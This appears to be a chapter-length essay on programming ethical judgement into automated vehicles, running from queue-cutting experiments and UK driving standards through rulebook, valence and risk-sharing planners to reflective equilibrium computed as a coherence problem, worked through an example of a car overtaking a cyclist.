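Psychologists can study how people decide to set a rule aside without first settling what judgement is. Awad, who also led the Moral Machine study, and his colleagues studied the rule against cutting in line, which nearly everyone knows. In 2020 they recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a queue at a deli, a single bathroom or airport security, and said whether different reasons for cutting in were acceptable. There were 25 reasons across the three places.

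They also rated how cutting in would affect the person doing it, the whole queue, and the first, middle and last people in the queue, from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). They then answered questions about how likely the situation was and what would happen if everyone in it cut in. Half the participants gave their verdicts before the ratings and half afterwards, but the order made no significant difference to the verdicts on any of the 25 cases.

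These are approximate results for five of the deli cases, calculated from the study's appendix.

| Why the customer wants to cut in | Buying something? | Said it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic, urgently needs sugar | yes | 89% |
| Dropped a soup spoon, needs another | no | 85% |
| Wants more tap water | no | 56% |
| Has questions about next week's catering order | no | 31% |
| Wants another soda | yes | 31% |

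Neither of two possible rules explains the participants' answers. A strict ban on cutting in would have produced low figures throughout. A more refined rule might let people cut in unless they want the main service, which at the deli is buying something. But most participants allowed the diabetic to buy food ahead of the queue, and most refused the customer with catering questions, who wasn't buying anything yet.

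The rating of what would happen if everyone did the same thing had the strongest correlation with the verdicts. The question resembles Kant's test of whether a person could want everyone to act on the same principle. For crossing the solid line, the answer depends on how the action is defined. People would die if everyone crossed whenever they felt like it, but probably little would go wrong if everyone crossed only to pass slow bicycles on clear straights.

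Awad and colleagues conclude that participants generally thought about the burden on others and not the benefit to the person cutting in. This may go too far, because their test compared people who rated the benefit differently within the same case. Need seems to matter a great deal between cases. Only about 31% of participants would let a very hungry customer who had fasted for a medical procedure cut in to buy food, compared with 89% for the diabetic.

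The researchers then built a model to predict each participant's verdicts. It extends a CP-net, a network of conditional preferences such as "red wine rather than white if there is meat". The simpler of its two versions uses the place, the reason for cutting in, and the participant's own ratings. It sorts each rating into one of four bands, then looks up the verdict that most people in that band gave on the same case. Each of these verdicts counts as one vote, and the majority decides. There are six votes, because the model leaves out the rating for the benefit to the person cutting in. If the vote is tied, the model uses the more common verdict for that place.

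The model predicted 78.7% of verdicts correctly, the same score as XGBoost, a standard machine learning method, although Awad and colleagues write in their abstract that their approach is more accurate than standard machine learning. Judging by the appendix, always guessing the more common answer to each case would be right about 72% of the time, so the ratings and the voting improve accuracy only modestly. The model's main advantage is that a person can follow how it reaches a verdict.

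The model is also less flexible than the people it imitates. Participants could judge an unfamiliar reason for cutting in, but the model looks up votes by reason and would have none for a reason beyond the original 25. It also relies on participants' ratings of who will suffer and how much, estimates that a car would have to make itself.

Other experiments examine the purpose of a rule more closely. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a study with 403 participants that varied whether a person who wanted to go to the front of a queue had already waited and received what they came for. In one case, the person had bought an apple that turned out to be rotten. He had already waited once, so letting him go to the front does little to defeat the point of the queue.

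Levine and colleagues propose that people sometimes imagine what those affected by a broken rule would agree to if they could discuss it. In one of their stories, a stranger offers a man called Hank a large sum to paint his neighbour's house blue. A rule forbids altering other people's property, but the neighbour might agree if the sum were large enough. The researchers argue that neither fixed rules nor adding up benefits can explain the patterns they found in people's verdicts.

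On the clear straight, the cyclist and both drivers behind him would probably agree to a wide pass across the line, but on the bend an oncoming driver would not. This reasoning resembles Aristotle's advice to ask what the lawmaker would have said, except that the question is what the people at risk would agree to. The experiments show how people judge, but people could all agree to something unfair to someone they forgot to consider.

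### Careful and competent driving

Traffic law uses both rules and judgement. A driver in Britain can obey the speed limit, stay on his side of the line and still commit careless driving if his driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. A court has to judge this from the circumstances.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to machines. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" by itself. The Act also requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

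The government asked for evidence on the standard in 2025. According to its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the responses gave no clear definition of careful and competent driving but described behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and paying particular attention to vulnerable road users. The government therefore based its draft principles on five themes: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. These are easier to test than "careful and competent", but an examiner still has to judge whether a car adapted well enough.

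The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a different method for automated lane-keeping systems. The method defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Aristotle explained virtue similarly, by referring to what a person of practical wisdom would decide. A regulator can use such a definition to decide whose driving to compare the car's with, although an engineer would still not know what to program.

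The British standard was still under discussion in 2026. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the consultation opened on 17 June with ten draft principles and closed on 9 September. Two days after it opened, the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted that the government had not yet listed any vehicle as automated under a 2018 Act. A draft United Nations regulation uses the same standard and, if adopted, should come into force in early 2027.

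Instructing a car to drive "safely" and "legally" does not settle what it should do behind a cyclist riding at 17 km/h on a clear, straight road with double white lines. Crossing the lines would break the rule, but a careful driver might well think it safer than keeping an impatient man waiting behind the bicycle. A court can consider such a case afterwards, but the engineers have to decide beforehand how the car will respond.

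## Putting values into a car's choice of path

The engineers' decisions about the cyclist have to be built into the penalties that the planner uses to compare candidate paths. Some paths stay behind the bicycle, some pass it closely within the lane, and others cross the lane line by different amounts. The planner discards those the car can't physically follow and scores the rest.

A path's total penalty, or *cost*, is often a weighted sum, such as:

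cost = w₁ × risk + w₂ × delay + w₃ × discomfort

Suppose overtaking saves ten seconds but adds 0.001 to the risk. Ignoring discomfort, the car will overtake rather than wait only if w₂ × 10 is more than w₁ × 0.001. The ratio of the two weights therefore sets how much added risk the car will accept to save a second, even if the engineers only adjusted the weights until the ride felt smooth. Researchers have tried to make such choices explicit by ranking rules, giving road users moral weights, and controlling how the car distributes risk.

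### Ranking the rules

Engineers at nuTonomy, the company that recorded nuScenes, ranked rules in a *rulebook*. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines each rule as a function that takes everything that happens along a path, including what other road users do, and returns a violation score, where zero means full compliance. A rule for a 45 km/h limit might return the number of seconds the car spends above 45. A rule against harming people might return the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes to reduce that energy.

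If the rules are fully ranked, the planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if the paths tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. Engineers can also leave some rules unranked and settle their order later, but until then some pairs of paths will be unranked too.

Censi and colleagues tried different rankings of rules on the planner of a Renault Zoe research car. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the planner stayed in its lane to pass a stationary vehicle and left a smaller gap. When they reversed the order, it crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room.

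In another test, they made two vehicles suddenly appear to the planner about 12 m ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 34 km/h and couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the other lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked above the rest, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. These tests show that the ranking controls the car's path, but they don't show which ranking is right.

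A strict ranking doesn't let a large gain on a lower rule make up for a small loss on a higher one. If clearance ranks above lane keeping and the required gap is 1.5 m, the car will cross the line rather than leave 1.49 m, however little the missing centimetre matters. If making progress ranks below both, the car will follow the cyclist at 14 km/h for as long as every overtaking path breaks one of the two rules. Censi and colleagues put a rule against being blocked above clearance and lane keeping, but their obstacle was stationary, so an engineer would have to decide whether a slow bicycle counts as a blockage. Rules of equal rank can be merged into a weighted sum, which allows trade-offs between them.

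nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They thought the ranking of rules about safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, and that engineers shouldn't choose it.

### Giving road users moral weights

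The *ethical valence theory* bases a car's decisions on people's claims instead of on rules. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) suppose that everyone on the road has a claim on how the car treats them, and that the claim is stronger the more badly they would be hurt. Each person also has a *valence*, a rank for how acceptable society finds it to favour their claim. A *moral profile* determines how the car combines claims and valences.

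Evans and colleagues draw on the Moral Machine's survey data for their sample ranking. Pedestrians under 18 come first, then pedestrians over 65, young car passengers, old car passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. An old passenger therefore outranks an adult pedestrian, despite having the car's protection. They acknowledge that the German commission's rules forbid distinctions by age but might allow ranking people only by type of road user.

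They calculate harm to a person as

harm = vulnerability × change in velocity in the collision

and average it over the possible results of an action. In their worked example, each of the main actions has an 80% chance of going as planned and a 10% chance of ending in each of the two neighbouring outcomes. The car can hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. One profile, "risk-averse altruism", protects whoever has the highest valence unless this puts the car's own passengers at severe risk. The other, "threshold egoism", protects the passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

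| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |

At 54 km/h, hitting either the wall or the other car could seriously injure the passengers, so the altruistic profile switches to protecting them. The passengers' expected harm is 2.46 if the car aims at the pedestrian, 7.02 if it aims at the other car, and 12.64 if it aims at the wall. The egoistic profile switches to protecting the pedestrian, who would be badly hurt. At 27 km/h, neither profile switches. These results follow from the profiles' definitions, but few people who chose a profile called altruism would expect it to run over a child at the higher speed. The example is a calculation with invented road users, not a test in traffic.

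In the 2020 version, valences affected the car only when every available action broke one of its basic duties, such as not endangering anyone, so they would make no difference when it passed a cyclist in ordinary conditions. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, proposed using valences all the time. The planner adds up penalties for converging with each nearby road user, weighting each penalty according to that person's valence relative to the passengers'. A higher weight for the cyclist makes the car slow down or leave more room, even if a collision is unlikely. They report no tests of this version.

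### Sharing out the risk

The most developed of these planners comes from Munich. In the version that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, each path gets a separate risk value for every road user:

risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and these predictions are used to calculate the probability of a collision. Harm is scored from 0 to 1 with a formula fitted to American crash data. The formula's inputs include masses, speeds, the angle of impact and whether a vehicle protects the person, but not age or sex.

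The planner then looks for paths that keep the risk below a maximum acceptable level. In one illustration, a car stays behind cyclists because overtaking would exceed this limit. The planner weighs risk, comfort and travel time to choose among the paths within the limit. If every path exceeds the limit, it chooses based on risk alone.

The risk part of the cost uses four principles:

- The *Bayes* principle lowers the average risk over everyone, which for a fixed group of people is the same as lowering the total.
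- *Equality* lowers the average difference in risk between pairs of people.
- *Maximin* lowers the greatest harm anyone could suffer, regardless of how likely it is.
- *Responsibility* gives less weight to the risk of people who create danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. Drivers also get a small share of responsibility just for bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the car faced much lower risks than with the selfish planner, while the car's own risk was similar. In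 the crashes that occurred, however, this planner and the selfish one did about the same amount of harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The tests support the claim that such a planner can shift estimated risk, but are weaker evidence that it would prevent injuries.

### One pass, two answers

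Suppose the car can either pass close to the cyclist, staying mostly in its lane, or pass wide while an oncoming car is some way off. This invented example leaves out the car's own passengers.

| | Passing close | Passing wide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.0020 | 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 |
| Oncoming driver | 0.0005 × 0.2 = 0.0001 | 0.009 × 0.2 = 0.0018 |
| **Total risk** | **0.0021** | 0.0023 |
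| **Worst individual risk** | 0.0020 | **0.0018** |
| **Difference in risk** | 0.0019 | **0.0013** |

Passing close gives the lowest total risk, while passing wide gives the lowest maximum risk to any one person. Both results use the same probabilities and harms, so better sensors wouldn't settle which path to choose. Someone has to decide whether to accept a higher total to reduce the risk to the person who faces the most, and the formula for risk provides no basis for that decision.

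The Munich planner's maximin principle doesn't break the tie, because it leaves out probability and the greatest possible harm is 0.5 on both paths. When the principles have equal weights, the equality principle determines the choice, and the car passes wide. The car would pass close only if average risk had more than six times the weight of equality.

Small changes to how risks are weighted can also reverse the result, even if the car still chooses the path with the lowest total risk. If the cyclist's risk counts 1.2 times as much as the driver's, as a valence might require, the totals become 0.0025 for passing close and 0.0024 for passing wide. Discounting the oncoming driver's risk by 12% because he is driving a car also reverses the result. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.0019 per person rules out passing close, and a maximum of 0.0015 rules out both options, so the car waits.

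The difference between the totals is also probably smaller than the error in the estimates. If the chance of hitting the cyclist on the close pass is 0.0045 instead of 0.004, passing wide has the better total. That is one extra collision in 2,000 passes, which would be hard for a planner to detect.

A close pass that frightens the cyclist without touching him affects these figures only through the chance of a collision. Engineers could add a separate penalty for such a pass, as nuTonomy considered doing for farm animals.

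Combining several principles in one cost doesn't resolve conflicts between them. These conflicts are part of the debate that followed the Munich work, in which Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), critics object that some of the principles are taken out of context and may directly oppose each other in certain situations. The example shows such a conflict in an ordinary overtake. People who care about both total harm and fairness face the same conflict, so it isn't necessarily a fault, and the weights at least make it visible.

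### Risk from the cyclist's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the Munich planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. The planner can take into account that the car is about to pull out, but a cyclist may not have noticed the car and could swerve round a pothole in a way he wouldn't if he had. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain each road user is about what the car will do, and calculates the risk from that person's point of view.

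A simulation study compared three settings in 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. An egoistic car minimised its own risk, an altruistic car minimised everyone else's, and a collective car minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic car had the highest overall risk because it took on so much risk itself.

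The setting also changed how the car drove. At one merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. A planner like this would have a reason to stay back from the cyclist until he looked over his shoulder.

The other vehicles in these simulations didn't react to the car. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of what people expect a car to do are still at an early stage. Averaging the two sides is also a moral choice, since a low average can still leave one person with most of the risk, as the total did in the example.

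Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, proposes that when a crash is imminent, the car should brake by default rather than swerve. The car would not have to compare possible victims, and engineers could test this rule more easily than a set of moral weights. But the rule still affects who is put at risk. If the car brakes hard behind the cyclist, the man following too closely is more likely to hit it, and swerving might have spared him.

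### Driving "without ethics"

The five researchers who proposed the ethical valence theory never quite described it as an attempt to make the car a moral reasoner, though it looks like one. In 2020, they wrote that the car doesn't need free will or moral status, and that it doesn't compare moral principles but acts on the one its designers chose. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, four of the five went further and argued that machines can't make ethical decisions at all.

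The main reason Evans and colleagues give is that computers have no *semantics*, so the symbols they process mean nothing to them. Labelling an image "cat" doesn't teach a machine what a real cat is, and neither does training it on thousands of such images. Programmers and users supply the meaning. Evans and colleagues think this matters especially for values such as dignity, which they say nobody can compute or explicitly describe to a machine. People deliberate about such values by drawing on history, education and ideas of a good life, none of which the machine has.

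Evans and colleagues think engineers still have to consider ethics. They imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but its behaviour is still discriminatory to the people in front of it. For Evans and colleagues, machine ethics means building limits into such machines to minimise the harm they do. They would have the car use predefined risk parameters, the valences, and a decision rule selected by people.

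One possible rule is contractarian, based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. It lowers the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. It also requires the car to follow the traffic code and not endanger people who had no part in the situation, for example by driving onto the pavement. Alternatively, a utilitarian rule minimises the weighted sum of harms, and an egalitarian rule adds a penalty for unequal harm.

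The claim about semantics is disputed, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. The planner can leave more room for the cyclist without understanding what a cyclist is, as long as a higher weight is attached to the right object. If the system misclassifies the cyclist as a wheelie bin, the weight won't help, but that is a detection error. An engineer who believes that machines can understand symbols might still prefer fixed parameters because they are easier to inspect.

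### What the designers take on

Designers still make moral choices when they fix the parameters in advance, so "without ethics" describes how the car operates but not how it is built. They choose whether to count fright as harm, whether the cyclist's risk weighs more than a driver's, how much risk is acceptable, and whether to minimise the total or the worst case. Evans and colleagues accept this, writing that putting a moral theory into an algorithm is less of a problem than selecting the theory and justifying it to society. They attribute the car's moral agency to its designers, manufacturers and others responsible for it.

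Poszler (2024), who worked on the Munich planner, describes a similar practice in opposite terms in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*. She writes that companies have to program decisions about risk in advance, and that doing so creates artificial moral agents. Engineers following either account could write the same code. The accounts differ on whether to call the result a moral agent, which has little effect on what the designers must decide. One of Poszler's essays lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition.

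Moving a choice from the driver to the designers also changes it. A driver decides about one cyclist on one road, while designers choose numbers that will apply to millions of passes they will never see. They may not know what their choice implies until they calculate it, as the altruistic car's collision with the pedestrian shows. They also have to treat some different situations alike. Geisslinger and colleagues mention one pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and another who is being chased. If the car's sensors can't tell them apart, the car assigns both the same share of responsibility, and the second pedestrian gets less protection even though nobody has judged that he deserves less.

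Some of the choices may come from people other than the designers. Evans and colleagues suggest estimating the planner's ordinary weights from recordings of human driving, so those drivers' habits would influence how much room the car gives the cyclist. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* proposes using society's preferences to create a formula for scoring the car's actions. In both cases, the designers still decide whose driving or opinions to use.

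Evans and colleagues suggest choosing the moral weights by agreeing on the right outcome in a set of standard cases and then searching for weights that produce it. If everyone agrees that the car should pass wide in the example, a weight of 1.2 for the cyclist is enough. But the same weight might send the car too close to an oncoming motorcyclist on another road. The designers could then change the weight, add a principle that distinguishes the two cases, or reconsider whether they were right about the first one.

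## Reflective equilibrium computed as coherence

Designers who adjust their weights to fit cases, and their views of cases to fit the weights, are looking for a *reflective equilibrium*, the state people reach when they have revised their judgements and principles to fit each other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the process for logic in the 1950s. According to Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Rawls named it and brought it into ethics to justify his theory of justice. Others have since tried to define this fit in a way that a computer can calculate.

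### Revising judgements and principles together

Goodman argued that rules of logic and inferences justify each other. He thought people should change a rule that leads to an inference nobody can accept, and drop an inference that breaks a rule they can't give up.

Rawls applied this idea to morality, starting from *considered judgements*, moral judgements made confidently and in good conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person judging should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should have no stake in the answer. The man flashing his headlights is angry and wants to get past, so his opinion that the car should cross the line on the bend doesn't qualify. Rawls also left out hesitant judgements. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought Rawls was too quick to exclude them, since they may turn out to rest on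 good principles.

Suppose a driver is confident that crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist is fine on a clear, straight road, but believes that nobody should ever cross a solid line. She could give up the judgement, or she could change the principle to "never cross a solid line unless you can see that the road is clear". She then tries the new principle on a road with a hidden farm entrance, where a tractor could pull out even though the road looks clear. She might add a condition about hidden entrances, or decide that she was too confident in her original judgement. She is in equilibrium when she has no reason to change her judgements or principles, although a new case could always give her one.

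If she only makes the opinions she started with consistent, the result is a *narrow* reflective equilibrium. Rawls preferred a *wide* one, which would require her to also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from science and philosophy. For example, if psychologists found that drivers badly misjudge the speed of oncoming cars, she would have a reason to rely more on the rule than she did before, and less on her own perception. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every possible principle and argument, so even a wide equilibrium is incomplete in practice.

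### A definition of coherence

Philosophers long left vague what it means for judgements and principles to fit together. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997), the philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt proposed a precise definition. They start with a set of *elements*, which can be anything a person might accept or reject, such as principles, judgements or possible actions.

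If two elements support each other, there is a *positive constraint* between them. A division of the elements into accepted and rejected satisfies this constraint by accepting both or rejecting both. If two elements conflict, there is a *negative constraint* between them, and a division satisfies it only by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the coherence of a division is

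W = the sum of the weights of all the constraints it satisfies

The task is to find the division with the highest W. Even the best division may leave some constraints unsatisfied.

In ethics, the elements are principles and judgements. A positive constraint connects a principle to a judgement it justifies, and a negative constraint connects elements that are inconsistent. Thagard and Verbeurgt use the same definition of coherence to choose between scientific theories and to work out whether "pen" in "the pen is in the bank" means a writing implement or an enclosure for animals.

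### The cyclist as a coherence problem

The car is on the straight behind the cyclist, with a solid line and a clear view. An invented network for this scene could have five elements:

- **A**: cross the line and pass
- **B**: wait
- **L**: never cross a solid line
- **M**: do not delay others needlessly
- **J**: crossing was fine in a similar clear case

L and M are principles, J is a considered judgement, and A and B are the actions to choose between.

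| Elements | Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| L and B | positive | 2 |
| M and A | positive | 1 |
| J and A | positive | 2 |
| A and B | negative | 4 |
| L and A | negative | 2 |
| M and B | negative | 1 |
| J and L | negative | 2 |

If the car accepts A, M and J and rejects B and L, it satisfies every constraint and scores 14. The positive constraint between L and B counts as satisfied because the car rejects both. But accepting B and L and rejecting the other three also scores 14, because the elements are still divided into the same two groups.

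This will happen whatever the weights are, because swapping the accepted and rejected elements never changes the score. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) call this the symmetry property in *Chapter 6 – Coherence* of an online textbook. They point out that a person who reversed all her beliefs, and so came to think that the Moon is made of cheese, would be exactly as coherent as before. Coherence between the five elements therefore can't determine whether the car should pass or wait.

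One way to break the tie is to add an element S that the car always accepts and link it to elements that have some credibility of their own. Suppose S has positive constraints with L (weight 3), J (weight 3) and M (weight 1).

| | Pass (accept A, M, J) | Wait (accept B, L) |
|---|---|---|
| The five elements | 14 | 14 |
| Links to S | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **18** | 17 |

Passing wins by one point. If the link from S to L has a weight of 5 instead of 3, waiting wins 19 to 18. The constraints between the five elements are the same in both versions, so the result depends on how credible the rule is before it is compared with anything else.

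In the version where passing wins, the rule and the earlier judgement have equal credibility and cancel out. The deciding point comes from M, the principle about delay, which has the least credibility of the three. Someone who saw only the verdict might easily assume that the earlier case had decided the outcome.

Thagard and Verbeurgt call a problem *discriminating* if it favours some elements in this way but allows them to be rejected, and *foundational* if the favoured elements must be accepted. If L had to be accepted, the car would wait with either weight. A *pure* problem favours no elements, which is why the original five produced a tie.

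### Finding the most coherent division

Five elements can be divided in only 32 ways, so a computer can check them all. With 100 elements, there are more than 10³⁰ ways. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the best division is *NP-hard*. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. They therefore compared faster methods that usually come close to the best division.

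One quick method considers the elements one at a time and puts each on the side where it adds more to the score. Its answer can depend on which element comes first. Another method starts with a random division and keeps switching whichever element raises the score most, until no switch helps. This method can get stuck in the version of the cyclist network where passing has the highest score, 18. If it arrives at waiting, which scores 17, switching any single element lowers the score to 16 or less. To reach passing, it would have to switch all five.

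A more sophisticated method, *semidefinite programming*, guarantees at least 87.8% of the highest possible score. Here, 87.8% of 18 is 15.8, so waiting would meet the guarantee while giving the opposite answer on every element. Blokpoel and van Rooij make the general point that a division can score almost as well as the best one and be completely different from it.

### The network version

Thagard's own programs use a simple neural network. Each element becomes a unit with an *activation* between −1 and 1. Positive constraints become links with positive weights, and negative constraints become links with negative weights. All the units usually start at the same small value, such as 0.01, and the program updates them together:

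netⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ(t)

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − d) + netⱼ(max − aⱼ(t)), if netⱼ > 0

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − d) + netⱼ(aⱼ(t) − min), otherwise

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, and netⱼ is the total input from the units linked to it. The decay rate d, typically 0.05, shrinks each activation towards zero. The maximum and minimum activations are 1 and −1, and the input has less effect as an activation nears the limit it is moving towards. The program repeats the update until the activations stop changing, then accepts every element whose unit has an activation above zero.

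To run this on the version where passing wins, let each point of weight be a link of 0.05 and keep S at 1. The first update of L is

net = 0.05 × (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.01) = 0.149

new activation = 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.149 × 0.99 = 0.157

The activations develop as follows.

| Unit | After 1 update | After 10 updates | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cross and pass) | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.86 |
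| B (wait) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| L (never cross) | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| M (do not delay) | 0.06 | 0.30 | −0.42 |
| J (similar case) | 0.16 | 0.56 | −0.32 |

The network settles on waiting, even though passing has the higher score. L supports waiting and opposes passing, while J supports passing but has no direct link to waiting. In the early updates, L and J grow at almost the same rate, so their effects on passing nearly cancel, while waiting gets L's full support. Once waiting is ahead, it pushes passing down. If passing starts at 0.3 instead of 0.01, the network settles on passing.

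Thagard and Verbeurgt warn that a network may settle on a division that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. This was not much of a problem in their tests, on subjects such as scientific theories and legal cases. The networks, some with more than 150 propositions, settled within 200 updates and gave the same results as semidefinite programming except in how they handled ties. The cyclist network may be an unusual case, but it shows that an engineer can't assume the network's answer is the most coherent one, so with five elements it is safer to check all 32 divisions.

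### The model of Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker

Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker applied Thagard's theory to machine ethics in 2016 and, more fully, in *Computational models of ethical decision-making* (2017). They treat reflective equilibrium as a constraint-satisfaction problem, so that a system can assess several ethical principles together and handle conflicts between them according to context. In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) describe the 2016 version as a way to support an artificial ethical adviser and to design models of decision-making. Yilmaz's group also developed a small specialised programming language for writing such models.

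They draw on what they call multi-coherence theory. Thagard's own *Ethical coherence* combines four kinds of coherence, which can connect principles and consequences in one network:

- *Deductive* coherence connects a principle with the judgements that follow from it, as "never cross a solid line" supports waiting.
- *Explanatory* coherence connects a hypothesis with the facts it would explain. A hidden farm entrance would explain why the line continues along the straight.
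- *Analogical* coherence connects similar cases, such as J and the present pass.
- *Deliberative* coherence connects actions with the goals they promote, so this is where consequences come in. Passing gets the people in the car to their destination sooner.

Context can change such a network by changing its links. Suppose the car is back on the bend. The clear case is no longer similar, so an engineer removes the link between J and A. She also adds an element that the car must accept, "an oncoming car may be hidden", with a negative constraint of 3 against passing. With the original links to S, passing now scores 16. The best division scores 19 and accepts B, L and J, so the car waits and accepts the rule but keeps the judgement that crossing was fine in the clear case. The result is sensible, but the engineer had to know which links to change.

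In 2017, Yilmaz also proposed a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory to simulate how people decide. He argued that consequences, obligations, duties and principles can be incompatible in a way that prevents people from evaluating them together. People then consider one perspective after another, and the order can affect the verdict. In a coherence problem, the order of the elements doesn't affect which division scores highest, so Thagard's definition alone doesn't explain these effects, although the quick method that takes elements one at a time might. Ignoring order is a drawback when simulating a driver, but it seems to be an advantage when advising one, because whether the car should cross the line shouldn't depend on whether the driver thought of the cyclist or the delay first.

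### Who sets the weights

Huntsman and Thomas (2025) point out in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* that modellers have nearly always built coherence networks by hand, and they test whether language models can do it. Someone has to decide that a rule and a judgement conflict and how much that matters. The car passes if the link from S to L is 3, there is a tie at 4, and the car waits at 5, but nobody can measure the credibility of a traffic rule that finely.

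Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Attributing Responsibility in AI-Induced Incidents*, avoid part of the problem by giving every link a weight of 1. The starting activations then reflect any disagreements. For moral claims, they propose using the average of survey answers, from −1 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement. If tests give a factual claim a probability P, it starts at 2P − 1, so a 90% probability becomes 0.8.

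They tried this on an invented case in which a doctor follows an AI system's wrong diagnosis. The network has 30 claims about who is responsible and why, and uses Thagard and Verbeurgt's update formula. The links between the claims are the same in every run, but the result depends on the starting values. Starting the claim that the algorithm has a design error at 0.8 leads to the conclusion that both the developer and the doctor are responsible. Starting the claim that the doctor made an operational mistake at 0.6 leads to the conclusion that only the doctor is responsible. Starting two claims in favour of shared social responsibility at 0.8 leads to the conclusion that no individual is responsible.

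Ge and Zhu regard this dependence on starting beliefs as useful because the results can change as people's views about responsibility change. That may suit a tool for finding an outcome people will accept, but it also gives whoever runs the survey a large influence on the verdict. An average of zero could come from a population with no opinion or from one that is sharply divided, and the network would treat the two the same.

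One of the 30 claims is an analogy with the crash in Tempe. Ge and Zhu summarise the crash as a case in which responsibility fell on the test operator, not the developer of the algorithm, which leaves out the NTSB's criticism of Uber. The network can measure how well this summary fits the other claims, but not whether it is fair.

### What the network leaves out

The five-element network accepts or rejects the elements it is given, but it can't rewrite them the way the driver did when she changed "never cross a solid line" to "never cross a solid line unless you can see that the road is clear". An engineer could add her new principle as a sixth element, but then the engineer would be doing the reflecting. Jonker and colleagues write that wide reflective equilibrium isn't meant to offer a "quasi-algorithmic" procedure for moral decisions. A formal model by Beisbart, Betz and Brun comes closer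 to reflective equilibrium than the network does, because it represents the back-and-forth adjustment.

The links also depend on a good deal of prior judgement. In one of Thagard's examples, the principle that capital punishment is wrong supports the judgement that a particular murderer, Paul Bernardo, should not be executed. That follows only with the extra premise that executing him would be capital punishment. Nobody would dispute this premise, but annotators do disagree about whether squeezing past a cyclist treats the cyclist unfairly. Someone has to settle that question before linking "don't treat people unfairly" to "don't squeeze past".

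Constraints between pairs of elements also can't express a conflict that arises only among three. On a narrow road, "stay in the lane", "leave the cyclist two metres" and "pass now" may be impossible together even though any two are compatible. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge this limitation, and Huntsman and Thomas propose an extension to deal with it.

### Whether a coherent set can be wrong

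A driver might believe that bicycles don't belong on the road, that frightening cyclists teaches them to stay off it, and that squeezing past them therefore benefits the public. These beliefs support each other, so a network containing only them would accept all three and satisfy every constraint, but that is no reason to think they are true.

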